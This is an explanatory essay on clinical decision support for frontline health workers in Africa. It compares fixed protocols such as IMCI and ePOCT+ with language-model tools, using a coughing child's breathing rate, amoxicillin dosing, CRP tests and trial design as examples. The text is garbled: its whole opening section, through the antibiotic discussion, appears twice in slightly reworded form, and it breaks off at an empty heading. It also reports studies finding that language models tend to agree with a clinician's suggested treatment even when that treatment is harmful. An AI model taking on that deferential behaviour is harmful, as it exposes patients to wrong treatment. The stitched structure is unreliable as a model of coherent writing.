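# Fixed protocols and open-ended language models as clinical support for frontline health workers

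## What a fixed protocol and a language model each do for a health worker

Clinical decision support is software that advises a health worker about a patient during the visit. In many poorer countries, the user is a frontline health worker, such as a nurse, clinical officer or community health worker, who gives first-contact care, usually without a doctor present. The software can now be either a fixed protocol or a large language model. A fixed protocol presents set questions and applies rules that clinicians wrote in advance, so the same answers always give the same advice. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, writes a reply to whatever text it receives. Its advice can be open-ended, meaning free text about any condition.

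### The workers and their training

In Kenya, clinical officers deliver much of primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes their training as a three-year diploma followed by a year of supervised internship. They then see patients of all ages with every sort of complaint. Nigeria's community health extension workers also train for three years. According to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), their diploma emphasises outreach, basic preventive and curative care, maternal health and referral. They generally work under a nurse or physician, though in a rural or understaffed post they may in practice be the main provider.

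Many community health workers have far less training and support. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* that those in Rwanda typically have limited formal clinical training and rely on targeted courses and a national decision algorithm. Some follow the algorithm on paper. By December 2024, another 1,500 had it in a phone app with the same closed decision tree.

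There are too few doctors to fill the gap. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the richer countries of the OECD. It also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. If that is roughly right, getting more patients to a clinic could prevent less than half of these deaths, and much depends on what the health worker does once patients arrive.

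### From paper guideline to software

The best-known protocol for that visit is the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a guideline for sick children under five that the World Health Organization launched in the 1990s. More than 100 countries have adopted it. *Digitalizing Clinical Guidelines*, by Beynon, Guérin and colleagues, reports that full implementation may cut child mortality by 15%, but that health workers in many countries follow the guideline poorly.

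For children from 2 months up to 5 years, the IMCI chart booklet starts with danger signs, such as convulsions or inability to drink, which call for urgent referral whatever else the worker finds. It then covers cough or difficult breathing, diarrhoea, fever and ear problems in turn, and adds screening for malnutrition, anaemia and HIV. For each symptom, the worker asks some questions, looks and listens for certain signs, picks a classification and reads off the treatment. A classification is a label tied to an action, and is cruder than a hospital diagnosis. WHO kept the scope narrow so that workers with little training could learn and use the booklet.

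Software can run the same sequence. A rule engine, the part of the program that applies written rules to recorded values without a language model, classifies the recorded findings and returns a treatment or referral. Developers can't simply transcribe the booklet, because parts of it are too vague for a program to follow. Beynon and colleagues compared four IMCI-based tools, including ePOCT+, which Swiss institutes developed with partners in Africa and Asia, and found marked differences between them despite the shared starting point. For a fever that is neither malaria nor measles, for example, the booklet advises the worker to look for a bacterial cause and give an "appropriate" antibiotic. Its footnotes list some symptoms and signs, but no clear criteria. A program can't interpret "appropriate" as a person might, so most developers wrote their own criteria.

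WHO's SMART Guidelines scheme separates the steps from guideline to software into five layers: the narrative guideline, a semi-structured specification that clinicians can read, machine-readable code, working software, and algorithms that learn from data. Because the layers are separate, a reviewer can find where a rule departs from the guideline.

### One child at 44 breaths a minute, and at 38

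Suppose an 18-month-old who weighs 11 kg has had a cough for three days. The worker first checks for danger signs. WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) lists the danger signs for pneumonia as inability to drink or breastfeed, vomiting everything, convulsions, lethargy or unconsciousness, stridor (a harsh noise on breathing in) and low blood oxygen. This child has none of them. The lower chest wall does not draw in with each breath, and the child is not wheezing; a wheeze would call for a trial of an inhaler first. The worker then counts 44 breaths in a full minute while the child is calm.

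What counts as fast depends on age. From 2 months up to 12 months the threshold is 50 breaths a minute or more; from 12 months up to 5 years it is 40 or more. The cough branch, in the order the program works through it, looks like this:

| Finding | Classification | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Any danger sign | Severe pneumonia or very severe disease | First dose of antibiotic, urgent referral |
| Chest indrawing | Pneumonia | Oral amoxicillin at home for five days |
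| Fast breathing only | Pneumonia | Oral amoxicillin for five days, or three where HIV is rare |
| None of these | Cough or cold | No antibiotic; home care and advice on when to return |

At 18 months, 44 breaths per minute is above the cutoff, so the child has pneumonia by the IMCI definition and gets amoxicillin. The current WHO dose is at least 40 mg per kilogram twice a day, so an 11 kg child needs at least 440 mg each time, or two 250 mg tablets. A policy brief from WHO (2014) gives community health workers the same dose by weight band, with two tablets twice a day for five days for any child of 10 to 19 kg. But for children over 12.5 kg, two tablets provide less than 40 mg per kilogram, so the band and the formula disagree. A worker with a paper chart may never notice this, but a programmer has to decide which rule to follow.

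If the child took 38 breaths a minute and everything else stayed the same, the classification would be the last row, cough or cold. The health worker would not give amoxicillin, but would recommend a soothing drink for the throat and advise returning at once if breathing becomes fast or difficult or the child stops drinking. Age can also change the result. A 10-month-old breathing 44 times a minute is below the threshold of 50 for that age and would also go home without an antibiotic.

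Anyone can trace this advice to a comparison between two numbers, and the same numbers always produce the same advice. But the cutoff is crude. A child taking 39 breaths a minute is hardly healthier than one taking 40, and the WHO panel behind the 2024 guideline accepts that some children with fast breathing probably gain nothing from an antibiotic. The rule also doesn't distinguish a careful count from a guess. Beynon and colleagues note that these tools tend to make answers mandatory, which stops a worker from skipping the breathing rate but not from entering a plausible guess. And if the grandmother mentions that the coughing began while the child was eating groundnuts, which might mean the child inhaled a nut, the IMCI cough branch has no question under which the worker can record it.

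### The same child through a language model

With a language model, the worker instead writes a note, such as "18-month-old boy, 11 kg, cough for three days, drinking well, no convulsions, no chest indrawing, breathing rate 44." The software combines the note with a prompt, a set of instructions the worker normally never sees, and sends both to the model.

Two published prompts show what such instructions contain. Korom and colleagues give the prompt for AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinical officers' records in Nairobi. It assigns the model a role and a setting, defines three alert colours, states which vital signs to expect at which age, supplies sample cases with the desired answers, and sets a fixed output format. The prompt that Abaluck and colleagues used in Nigeria tells the model to act as an attending physician giving feedback to a community health worker. It names the seven tests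 the clinic can run, rules out imaging, restricts malaria treatment to patients with a positive test, and specifies two or three short, actionable sentences at the start.

The model then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. For this child, a good reply would probably state that 44 is fast for the age, recommend amoxicillin with a dose, and list reasons to return. The reply might be identical to the IMCI answer, but no line of code has compared 44 with the threshold of 40. The threshold affects the reply only because the training text or the prompt made that continuation likely. With 38 in the note, a good model will most likely advise against the antibiotic, whereas the rule engine will always do so.

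A setting called temperature partly determines how much a model's reply varies from run to run. A temperature *T* changes the weight of a candidate with probability *p* to *p*^(1/*T*), and the program then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. In an invented example, simplified to a single choice, suppose "give amoxicillin" has a probability of 70% and "no antibiotic" has 30%. At a temperature of 1, the reply would be "no antibiotic" in three runs out of ten. At 0.1, the setting Agweyu and colleagues report for their trial in Kenya, it would be "give amoxicillin" more than 99.9% of the time.

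A low temperature makes replies to the same note more consistent, but not replies to two notes that describe the same child differently. If another worker's phrasing moves the probabilities to 45% for an antibiotic and 55% for no antibiotic, the model at the low temperature now picks "no antibiotic" in about 88% of runs. Small changes in wording can therefore matter more at a low temperature, at least when the two options are about equally likely. Newer models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can improve the answer, but they still produce that reasoning token by token.

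If a health worker's note ends "likely pneumonia, starting amoxicillin", the model is more likely to agree, whatever the breathing rate. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that clinicians' input can lead models to either kind of recommendation. Its method includes a grader that marks whether a model has adopted a suggested next step in its own plan. Careful prompt-writing does not reliably prevent this influence. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) compared plain and engineered prompts on three models across five stages of clinical decision-making, and found that the engineered prompts did not always do better.

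A language model also follows instructions in a prompt less reliably than a program follows its rules. The Nigerian prompt describes high blood pressure as a low priority, to be addressed only alongside signs of a severe cardiac condition. But in the sample reply that Abaluck and colleagues print with it, for a patient with a painful leg joint, the model begins with a blood pressure of 163/107 and advises treatment if the reading persists. This advice departs from the prompt, although it is defensible because the worker had planned to give naproxen, which can raise blood pressure.

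When a health worker hasn't counted a coughing child's breathing rate, a fixed protocol with a mandatory field for it stops if the field is left blank. A language model receives a slightly shorter note that still looks ordinary, and nothing requires its reply to mention the missing count. The model may well advise the worker to count, but it may also reassure them because the note says the child is "drinking well".

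A carefully written prompt can guard against this. The AI Consult prompt for vital signs addresses the omission, but in two incompatible ways. Its list of severity levels puts a respiratory complaint without a recorded breathing rate under yellow, an advisory alert. A principle further down puts the same omission under red, the alert a clinician must acknowledge before going on, and a sample case of a four-year-old with cough and difficult breathing is also rated red. Someone would have to settle that conflict before a rule engine could run predictably, but the model will return a colour even if no one does. The Nigerian prompt has no instruction about breathing rate.

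Free text lets the model use information that no written rule covers. If the worker types in the grandmother's remark about groundnuts, the model can connect it with an inhaled object and suggest referral.

### Why restraint matters, and how trials check it

Much of the argument over these tools concerns amoxicillin. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones more room to multiply and spread, so giving it to a child with a viral cold doesn't help the child and harms later patients, and perhaps the same child later on. Price does little to limit prescribing, since a five-day course of 20 tablets costs 44 US cents at the 2.2 cents per tablet that WHO quotes. Withholding the drug is also risky. Pneumonia and diarrhoea together killed an estimated 1.17 million children under five in 2021. WHO's panel pooled four trials with 7,699 children, most of whom had fast breathing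 as their main sign of pneumonia, and found that treatment failure by day 14 was 16% lower with amoxicillin than without it. The panel weighed that benefit against the risk of resistance and, on balance, favoured treatment.

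## What a fixed protocol and a language model each do for a health worker

Clinical decision support is software that advises a health worker about a patient during the visit. In many poorer countries the user is a frontline health worker, such as a nurse, clinical officer or community health worker, who gives first-contact care, usually without a doctor present. Two kinds of software can now provide this advice. With a fixed protocol, the worker answers set questions and the software applies rules that clinicians wrote in advance, so the same answers always give the same advice. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, generates a reply to whatever text it receives, so its advice can be open-ended, meaning free text about any condition. A combined design uses a language model for part of the work and written rules for the rest.

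### The workers and their training

Clinical officers deliver much of Kenya's primary care. They complete three years of academic training and a supervised internship year, then see patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Nigeria's community health extension workers hold a three-year diploma that emphasises outreach, basic preventive and curative care, maternal health and referral (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). They generally work under a nurse or physician, but in rural or understaffed posts they may in practice be the main provider.

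Many community health workers have far less training. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) reports that those in Rwanda typically have limited formal clinical training and rely on targeted courses and a national decision algorithm. Some follow the algorithm on paper, and by December 2024, 1,500 had it in a phone app that used the same closed decision tree.

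*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that sub-Saharan Africa has too few doctors, about 0.3 per 1,000 people compared with 3.9 in the richer countries of the OECD. The paper also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. If that is roughly right, getting patients to a clinic solves less than half of the problem, and much depends on what the health worker does once they arrive.

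### From paper guideline to software

The best-known protocol for guiding a health worker's visit with a sick child is the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), the World Health Organization's guideline for children under five. WHO launched it in the 1990s, and more than 100 countries have adopted it. *Digitalizing Clinical Guidelines*, by Beynon, Guérin and colleagues, reports that full implementation may cut child mortality by 15%, but that health workers in many countries follow the guideline poorly.

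For children from 2 months up to 5 years, the IMCI chart booklet starts with danger signs, such as convulsions or inability to drink, which call for urgent referral whatever else the worker finds. It then covers four groups of symptoms in turn (cough or difficult breathing, diarrhoea, fever, ear problems) and adds screening for malnutrition, anaemia and HIV. For each symptom, the worker asks some questions, looks and listens for certain signs, picks a classification and reads off the treatment. A classification is cruder than a hospital diagnosis, and each one is tied to an action. WHO deliberately kept the scope narrow so that workers with little training could use the booklet without being overwhelmed.

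Software can run the same sequence. A rule engine, which applies written rules to recorded values without a language model, classifies the recorded findings and produces a treatment or referral. Building such a tool takes more than transcribing the booklet, which leaves some decisions undefined. Beynon and colleagues found marked differences among four IMCI-based tools, one of them from the family that includes ePOCT+, which Swiss institutes developed with partners in Africa and Asia. For a fever that is neither malaria nor measles, the booklet advises the worker to look for a bacterial cause and give an "appropriate" antibiotic. Its footnotes list some symptoms and signs, but no clear criteria. Most of the developers added their own criteria because a program, unlike a health worker, cannot act on such a vague instruction.

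WHO's SMART Guidelines scheme translates a guideline into software in layers: the narrative guideline, a semi-structured specification that clinicians can read, machine-readable code, and working software. A fifth layer is for algorithms that learn from data. Because the layers are separate, a reviewer can find where a rule departs from the guideline.

### One child at 44 breaths a minute, and at 38

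An 18-month-old who weighs 11 kg has had a cough for three days. The worker first checks for the danger signs that WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) lists for pneumonia: inability to drink or breastfeed, vomiting everything, convulsions, lethargy or unconsciousness, stridor (a harsh noise on breathing in) and low blood oxygen. The child has none of these, and the lower chest wall does not draw in with each breath. There is also no wheeze; a wheeze would call for a trial of an inhaler first. The worker then counts 44 breaths in a full minute while the child is calm.

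What counts as fast depends on age. From 2 months up to 12 months the threshold is 50 breaths a minute or more; from 12 months up to 5 years it is 40 or more. The cough branch, in the order the program works through it, looks like this:

| Finding | Classification | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Any danger sign | Severe pneumonia or very severe disease | First dose of antibiotic, urgent referral |
| Chest indrawing | Pneumonia | Oral amoxicillin at home for five days |
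| Fast breathing only | Pneumonia | Oral amoxicillin for five days, or three where HIV is rare |
| None of these | Cough or cold | No antibiotic; home care and advice on when to return |

A rate of 44 breaths a minute is above the cutoff for an 18-month-old, so IMCI classifies the child as having pneumonia and the child gets amoxicillin. The current WHO guideline sets the dose at at least 40 mg per kilogram twice a day, which for an 11 kg child means at least 440 mg, or two 250 mg tablets. A WHO policy brief for community health workers (2014) sets the dose by weight band and also gives two tablets twice a day, for five days, to any child of 10 to 19 kg. For children over 12.5 kg, however, two tablets provide less than 40 mg per kilogram. A programmer encoding the protocol has to decide which text to follow, though a worker with a paper chart may never notice the discrepancy.

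If the count were 38 and everything else stayed the same, the child would fall in the last row, cough or cold. The health worker would give no amoxicillin, recommend a soothing drink for the throat, and say to come back at once if breathing becomes fast or difficult or the child stops drinking. Age can also change the classification. A 10-month-old breathing 44 times a minute is under the threshold of 50 and would also go home without an antibiotic.

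Anyone can trace this advice to one comparison between two numbers, and it does not change from day to day. But the comparison is blunt. A child at 39 breaths a minute is hardly healthier than a child at 40, and the panel behind the 2024 guideline accepts that some children with fast breathing probably gain nothing from an antibiotic. The rule also gives the same advice whether the worker counted carefully or guessed. Beynon and colleagues note that these tools tend to make answers mandatory, which stops a worker from skipping the breathing rate but not from entering a plausible number. And if the grandmother mentions that the coughing began while the child was eating groundnuts, which might mean an inhaled nut, the IMCI cough branch has no question where the worker can record it.

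### The same child through a language model

With a language model, the worker instead writes a note, such as "18-month-old boy, 11 kg, cough for three days, drinking well, no convulsions, no chest indrawing, breathing rate 44." The software combines this note with a prompt, a set of instructions that the worker normally doesn't see, and sends both to the model.

Two published examples show what such instructions contain. Korom and colleagues published the instructions for AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinical officers' records in Nairobi. These give the model a role and a setting, define three colours of alert, list the vital signs to expect at each age, provide sample cases with the desired answers, and specify a fixed output format. The prompt that Abaluck and colleagues used in Nigeria instructs the model to act as an attending physician giving feedback to a community health worker.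 It lists the seven tests the clinic can run, rules out imaging, restricts malaria treatment to patients with a positive test, and requires the feedback to start with two or three short, actionable sentences.

The model then generates its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. For this child, a good reply would probably describe 44 as fast for the age and recommend amoxicillin, with a dose and reasons to return. It might match the IMCI answer exactly, but no line of code has compared 44 with 40. The threshold affects the reply only because the training text, or the prompt, made that continuation likely. With 38 in the note, a good model will most likely advise against the antibiotic, whereas the rule engine will do so every time.

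A setting called temperature partly determines how much the reply varies from run to run. If a candidate has probability *p*, a temperature *T* changes its weight to *p*^(1/*T*), and the program rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers and the choice made in a single step, that "give amoxicillin" has a probability of 70% and "no antibiotic" 30%. At a temperature of 1, the model would advise against the drug in three runs out of ten. At 0.1, the setting that Agweyu and colleagues report for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in their Kenyan trial, it would recommend amoxicillin more than 99.9% of the time.

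A low temperature makes the reply to one particular note more consistent, but it doesn't make the replies agree when two notes describe the same child differently. If another worker's phrasing shifts the probabilities to 45% for an antibiotic and 55% for no antibiotic, the model at low temperature now picks "no antibiotic" in about 88% of runs. When the two options are almost equally likely, a small change in wording can therefore matter more at a low temperature than at a high one. Newer models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can improve the answer, but they still produce that reasoning token by token.

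A worker's own opinion can influence a language model's reply. A note that ends "likely pneumonia, starting amoxicillin" may pull the reply towards agreement, whatever the breathing rate. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports this general effect, and its method includes a grader that marks whether a model has included a given next step in its own plan. Careful prompt-writing does not reliably solve the problem. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) compared plain and engineered prompts on three models across five stages of clinical decision-making, and found that the engineered prompts did not always improve performance.

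An instruction in a prompt is also less binding than a rule in a program. The Nigerian prompt describes high blood pressure as a low priority, to address only alongside signs of a severe cardiac condition. Yet Abaluck and colleagues print with it a sample reply, for a patient with a leg joint problem, that opens with a blood pressure of 163/107 and advises treatment if the reading persists. This advice departs from the prompt, though it is defensible because the worker had planned to give naproxen, which can raise blood pressure.

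If a health worker hasn't counted a coughing child's breathing rate, a fixed protocol with a mandatory field for it stops at the blank. A note without the rate still looks ordinary, and nothing requires a language model to mention the omission. The model may well advise the worker to count, but it may also reassure them because the note says the child is "drinking well".

A carefully written prompt can guard against this. The AI Consult prompt for vital signs covers a missing breathing rate, but it gives conflicting instructions. Its list of severity levels assigns yellow, an advisory alert, to a respiratory complaint with no recorded breathing rate. A later principle assigns red, an alert the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, and red is also the desired answer in a sample case of a four-year-old with cough and difficult breathing. The author of a rule engine would have to resolve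 this conflict before the tool could run, whereas a language model will return a colour even if the conflict remains. The Nigerian prompt doesn't mention breathing rate.

Free text lets a worker give the model details that no rule covers. If the worker types in the grandmother's remark about groundnuts, the model can connect it with an inhaled object and suggest referral.

### Why restraint matters, and how trials check it

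Much of the argument over these tools concerns amoxicillin. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones more room to multiply and spread, so giving it to a child with a viral cold brings no benefit and may make later infections harder to treat in other patients, and perhaps in the same child. Price does little to limit prescribing, since a full five-day course of 20 tablets costs 44 US cents at the 2.2 cents per tablet that WHO quotes. But withholding the drug can also be dangerous. Pneumonia and diarrhoea together killed an estimated 1.17 million children under five in 2021. The guideline panel pooled four trials of amoxicillin for fast-breathing pneumonia, with 7,699 children, and found that treatment failure by day 14 was 16% lower with the drug. The panel weighed that benefit against the risk of resistance and, on balance, favoured treatment.

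To find out whether a tool improves such decisions, researchers compare it with usual care, which is what health workers do without it. Assigning individual patients at random rarely works, because a clinician who has seen the tool's advice applies what they learned to later patients, including those assigned to usual care. A cluster trial therefore assigns whole clinics or clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers in Kenya for this reason. Cluster trials need more patients, because a clinician's habits affect all of their patients and each extra patient therefore adds less information than a patient from elsewhere would. If *m* patients share a clinician and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that assigns them individually. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a factor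 of 1.5, so their target of 9,000 patients carried about as much information as 6,000 assigned individually.

Most trials test whether a new approach is better than the old one, but a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by no more than a margin the researchers set in advance. This suits a tool meant to cut antibiotic use, since the hope is that children given fewer antibiotics will recover just as well, not faster. Suppose the margin is 1.5 percentage points of treatment failure and the trial observes no difference between the groups. The tool passes if the confidence interval runs from 1 point better to 1 point worse, but not if it runs from 2 points better to 2 points worse, because the tool could then be worse by more than the margin. A trial with no margin can find "no significant difference" simply because it enrolled too few patients. Agweyu and colleagues set no margin,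 and they caution against taking an absence of observed differences as proof of equal safety.

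## The case for fixed protocols

The fullest case for fixed protocols comes from the people who build them. They include the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute in Basel, Unisanté (a primary care and public health centre in Lausanne), the Ifakara Health Institute in Tanzania, and D-tree, a non-profit that develops digital tools for health workers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most illness at first contact falls into a limited number of patterns.
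2. Much poor care comes from steps that health workers leave out.
3. A tool that demands each step will restore the missing ones.
4. Clinicians can review rules written in advance before any patient meets them.

If all four hold, a worker with two or three years of training can give care close to the guideline with no doctor in the building.

### Common complaints and missed steps

Children's complaints do cluster. In *Digital Clinical Support Tools to Improve Child Health*, a doctoral thesis on ePOCT+, Tan (2024) tabulates children's complaints at 40 primary care facilities in Tanzania. In roughly 30,000 consultations with children from 2 months to 14 years old, 57% involved fever, 47% cough or difficult breathing, 22% diarrhoea or vomiting, and 12% a skin problem, and a child could have several of these. No other category exceeded about 3%. But a protocol for these four complaints needs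 far more than four rules, because the same complaint can have different causes. Fever alone can mean malaria, a urinary infection, meningitis or a cold. The figures also cover only children. Tan cites two reviews that found only one tool of this kind for acutely ill adolescents and adults, and it covered just three conditions, so the first premise remains largely untested in older patients.

On missed steps, Tan cites a study in Tanzania in which health workers checked all ten essential symptoms and signs in 20.7% of children when they used paper guidelines and in 70.9% when they used an electronic version. The study compared care before and after the tool was introduced, without randomising, so some of the gain may have come from the accompanying training and attention. Studies in Afghanistan, Nigeria and Burkina Faso also suggest that electronic tools reduce missed steps, and caregivers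 in one of them were glad that nurses touched the children "much more often than before". In South Africa, however, researchers found worse care with an electronic tool than with paper, and a 2021 systematic review judged the evidence for better primary care uncertain. Tan lists mental overload, low motivation and poor pay as reasons for skipping steps, and on-screen prompts can relieve the overload but can do little about the pay.

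The developers have also found limits to what software can make health workers do. During trials of early versions of ePOCT+, many clinicians did not measure breathing rate, temperature or weight, especially on busy days, and then could not continue. The developers responded by letting them estimate some values, with a warning that measuring is better. *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite* (Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues, 2023) argues that an honest estimate is better than an invented number or no use of the tool at all, because it at least makes the worker look at the child's breathing and lets a mentor see who needs help. The change is sensible, but it weakens the third premise. Later interviews showed that health workers often rejected the tool's diagnoses of malnutrition, and some explained that they had entered old or estimated measurements and didn't trust the result.

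### How clinicians wrote the rules of ePOCT+

Earlier tools from the same groups covered children from 2 months to 5 years. Health workers complained that they could not diagnose many of the children they saw, so the developers added younger infants and, in some countries, children up to 15. They chose new conditions by how common and dangerous each was, and by whether a primary care clinic could diagnose and treat it. For Tanzania they added injuries, urinary infections and abdominal pain, each of which accounted for 4% to 23% of outpatient visits in earlier studies. In Tan's later figures, injuries and muscle or joint problems together made up only 1.7% of visits. One of the earlier studies took place in an emergency department, which may explain much of the gap.

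The developers based the tool on IMCI and an algorithm they had already tested in a trial. They took the added conditions from national guidelines and searched the literature where those were too vague to yield a rule. To decide which signs a health worker could be expected to check, they drew on a Delphi survey (a structured method for collecting expert judgements, usually over several rounds) of 30 Tanzanian health workers. Partly because of the answers, they left out capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin), cool hands and feet, and a weak, fast pulse. Capillary refill is a good predictor of severe illness, but the developers judged that a sign workers can't assess reliably would do little good in a rule.

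There was limited evidence on how to predict which children will deteriorate. A systematic review by Tan and others found 18 studies with 24,530 feverish children, but only 765 of them came from primary care. Hospital studies may mislead, because the same sign can perform differently among sicker patients. The developers therefore analysed data from two earlier tools. Good predictors of treatment failure included IMCI danger signs, oxygen saturation below 90%, a mid-upper arm circumference below 12.5 cm, respiratory distress, and signs of anaemia or dehydration.

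Thirteen clinicians from six institutions reviewed the first draft. In each country, a panel from the health ministry or an independent expert group then assessed it for clinical validity, feasibility and fit with national policy. In Tanzania and Rwanda, panel members considered the more novel branches one at a time. Each member gave an opinion in turn, the group discussed the branch, and an absolute majority decided the final version. *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol* describes a similar sequence for a multi-country project, in which the software includes only algorithms that the ministry has approved, and ministries review feedback from test users before the final version reaches clinics.

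Reviewers can follow the rules because clinicians draw them. In medAL-*creator*, a clinician with no programming skills builds a decision tree by drag and drop. A second program, medAL-*reader*, turns the tree into the Android tablet app that health workers use. In the terms of WHO's SMART Guidelines, the readable specification and the machine-readable code become one object, which removes a translation step that could introduce errors. The developers then ran more than 500 invented cases through the app to check its output against the tree, and manually checked every drug dose by age and weight. Such checks can be much more thorough for written rules than for free text, but they show only that the app follows the tree, and the tree itself could still be wrong.

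Some problems appeared only when the team tried the tool with over 200 patients in 20 facilities. During one consultation, someone carried in a convulsing child. The clinician put down the tablet to treat the child and gave the wrong class of antibiotic at the wrong dose. The developers added an emergency button that opens the relevant guidance from any screen. After two days of training, health workers used the tool in a larger pilot of more than 2,000 consultations.

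A few of the questions call for judgement, such as whether a feverish child looks unwell and whether the child has severe difficulty breathing that needs referral. Two workers may answer these differently for the same child. Tan and colleagues included such questions because they feared that workers who followed a screen blindly would stop noticing things. They concede that nobody knows how well these impressions predict outcomes in such clinics. Workers can also reject a diagnosis or treatment that the tool proposes.

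### How test results enter the decision on antibiotics

ePOCT+ includes point-of-care tests, meaning quick tests done during the visit. In the Rwandan clinics that *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes, the clinician measures oxygen saturation in the consulting room, and a laboratory technician runs the blood tests that the algorithm recommends. Oxygen saturation and haemoglobin help to pick out children who are severely ill and may need referral. C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation and tends to rise further in bacterial infections than in viral ones, comes in afterwards. The order is a safety measure, since withholding an antibiotic is less risky once the worker has ruled out severe disease.

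Tan and colleagues justify the CRP test with Bayes' theorem. Few children over 2 months old without severe illness need an antibiotic, so a weak sign will mostly pick out children who don't. In odds form, the theorem is

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio of a positive finding is its sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a group of children need an antibiotic and that a sign has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. If 20% of the group needed one, the same sign would raise the probability to 43%. To reach 43% from a starting point of 5%, the finding would need a likelihood ratio of about 14. Adding CRP to a clinical sign is a way of getting closer to that. For a child with another illness that makes bacterial infection more likely, ePOCT+ can use a lower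 CRP cut-off, because the starting probability is higher.

The predecessor, e-POCT, had a simple branch for fever with cough. If the child had no life-threatening condition, the branch required a CRP of at least 80 mg/L and either chest indrawing or breathing that was fast for the child's age and temperature, since fever itself speeds up breathing. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues, 2017) compared e-POCT in Tanzania with ALMANACH, an older electronic tool derived from IMCI. The ALMANACH group used a single cut-off of 50 breaths a minute, according to the summary in *C-reactive protein point-of-care testing and complementary strategies to improve antibiotic stewardship*.

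Suppose the 18-month-old with a cough and 44 breaths a minute also has a fever, but no danger signs or chest indrawing. The advice on pneumonia would be:

| Rule | CRP of 20 mg/L | CRP of 100 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| IMCI booklet: 40 breaths a minute or more at this age | Antibiotic | Antibiotic |
| Comparison group: 50 breaths a minute or more | No antibiotic | No antibiotic |
| e-POCT: fast breathing or chest indrawing, plus CRP of 80 mg/L or more | No antibiotic | Antibiotic, if 44 still counts as fast after the temperature correction |

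All three rules are fixed and anyone can audit them, yet they give different results for this child. Thresholds also vary. Another trial gave antibiotics to feverish patients from 40 mg/L rather than 80, so a child with a CRP of 60 might get the drug under one rule and not the other. That trial reduced prescribing only modestly. Tan argues that many CRP trials fell short because workers used the test too little, ignored its results, or had no guidance on whom to test, so they tested many children who were unlikely to have a bacterial infection and got some false positives. An algorithm can specify both when to test and what to do with the result. The approach looks promising. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a cluster trial in Tanzania in which health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23.2%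 of consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% under usual care.

### One guideline, four sets of rules

The four IMCI-based tools that Beynon and colleagues compared are the best evidence that a protocol is not simply the guideline in electronic form. They were ePOCT+, ALMANACH, a tool from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and IeDA, which the charity Terre des hommes developed and which had reached 1,844 facilities in Burkina Faso. Some of the differences in scope:

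| Tool | Infants under 2 months | Fever other than malaria or measles | Skin problems | CRP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IeDA | Yes | Mentioned only, as in IMCI | Only if related to HIV | No |
| ALMANACH | Planned | Yes | Yes | No |
| MSFeCARE-Ped (MSF) | Planned | Yes | Yes | No |
| ePOCT+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some countries |

One of the tools covers more than 50 diagnoses that IMCI does not. The teams also disagreed about the order of a visit. ePOCT+ replaces the booklet's symptom-by-symptom sequence with all the history first, then the examination, then the tests. Some of this variation is deliberate adaptation to local diseases and resources, which WHO encourages, but much of it arose because each team filled gaps in the guideline in its own way. A ministry that adopts one of these tools therefore adopts its developers' clinical judgements along with WHO's.

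The builders accept this, but reply that someone always has to interpret the guideline. With the paper booklet, each health worker decides during the visit what counts as an "appropriate" antibiotic, and nobody records the reasoning. In the experience of the groups that Beynon and colleagues brought together, this vagueness often led workers to prescribe too many antibiotics. With a protocol, a panel interprets the guideline beforehand, and can debate the interpretation and write down the result. All four groups agreed that the algorithm needs a version clinicians can read, kept up to date as the software changes. They also want guideline writers to be more precise, and they back WHO's SMART scheme as a common format.

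This is a good answer to the charge that the rules are arbitrary, because a health ministry can inspect a written interpretation and reject it. It is weaker evidence that the rules are correct. A panel can vote for a poor cut-off, and the software will then apply it in every clinic that uses the tool, whereas one clinician's bad habit affects only that clinician's patients. If someone notices the error, the developers can also correct it everywhere at once. The rules were also harder to inspect than they should have been, because the four groups drew their algorithms in different formats and WHO had not yet published its specification for child health. The comparison comes from a mostly Swiss-based group of developers describing their own products. They showed that the rules differ but did not test which set is better for children.

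### The same idea on the telephone

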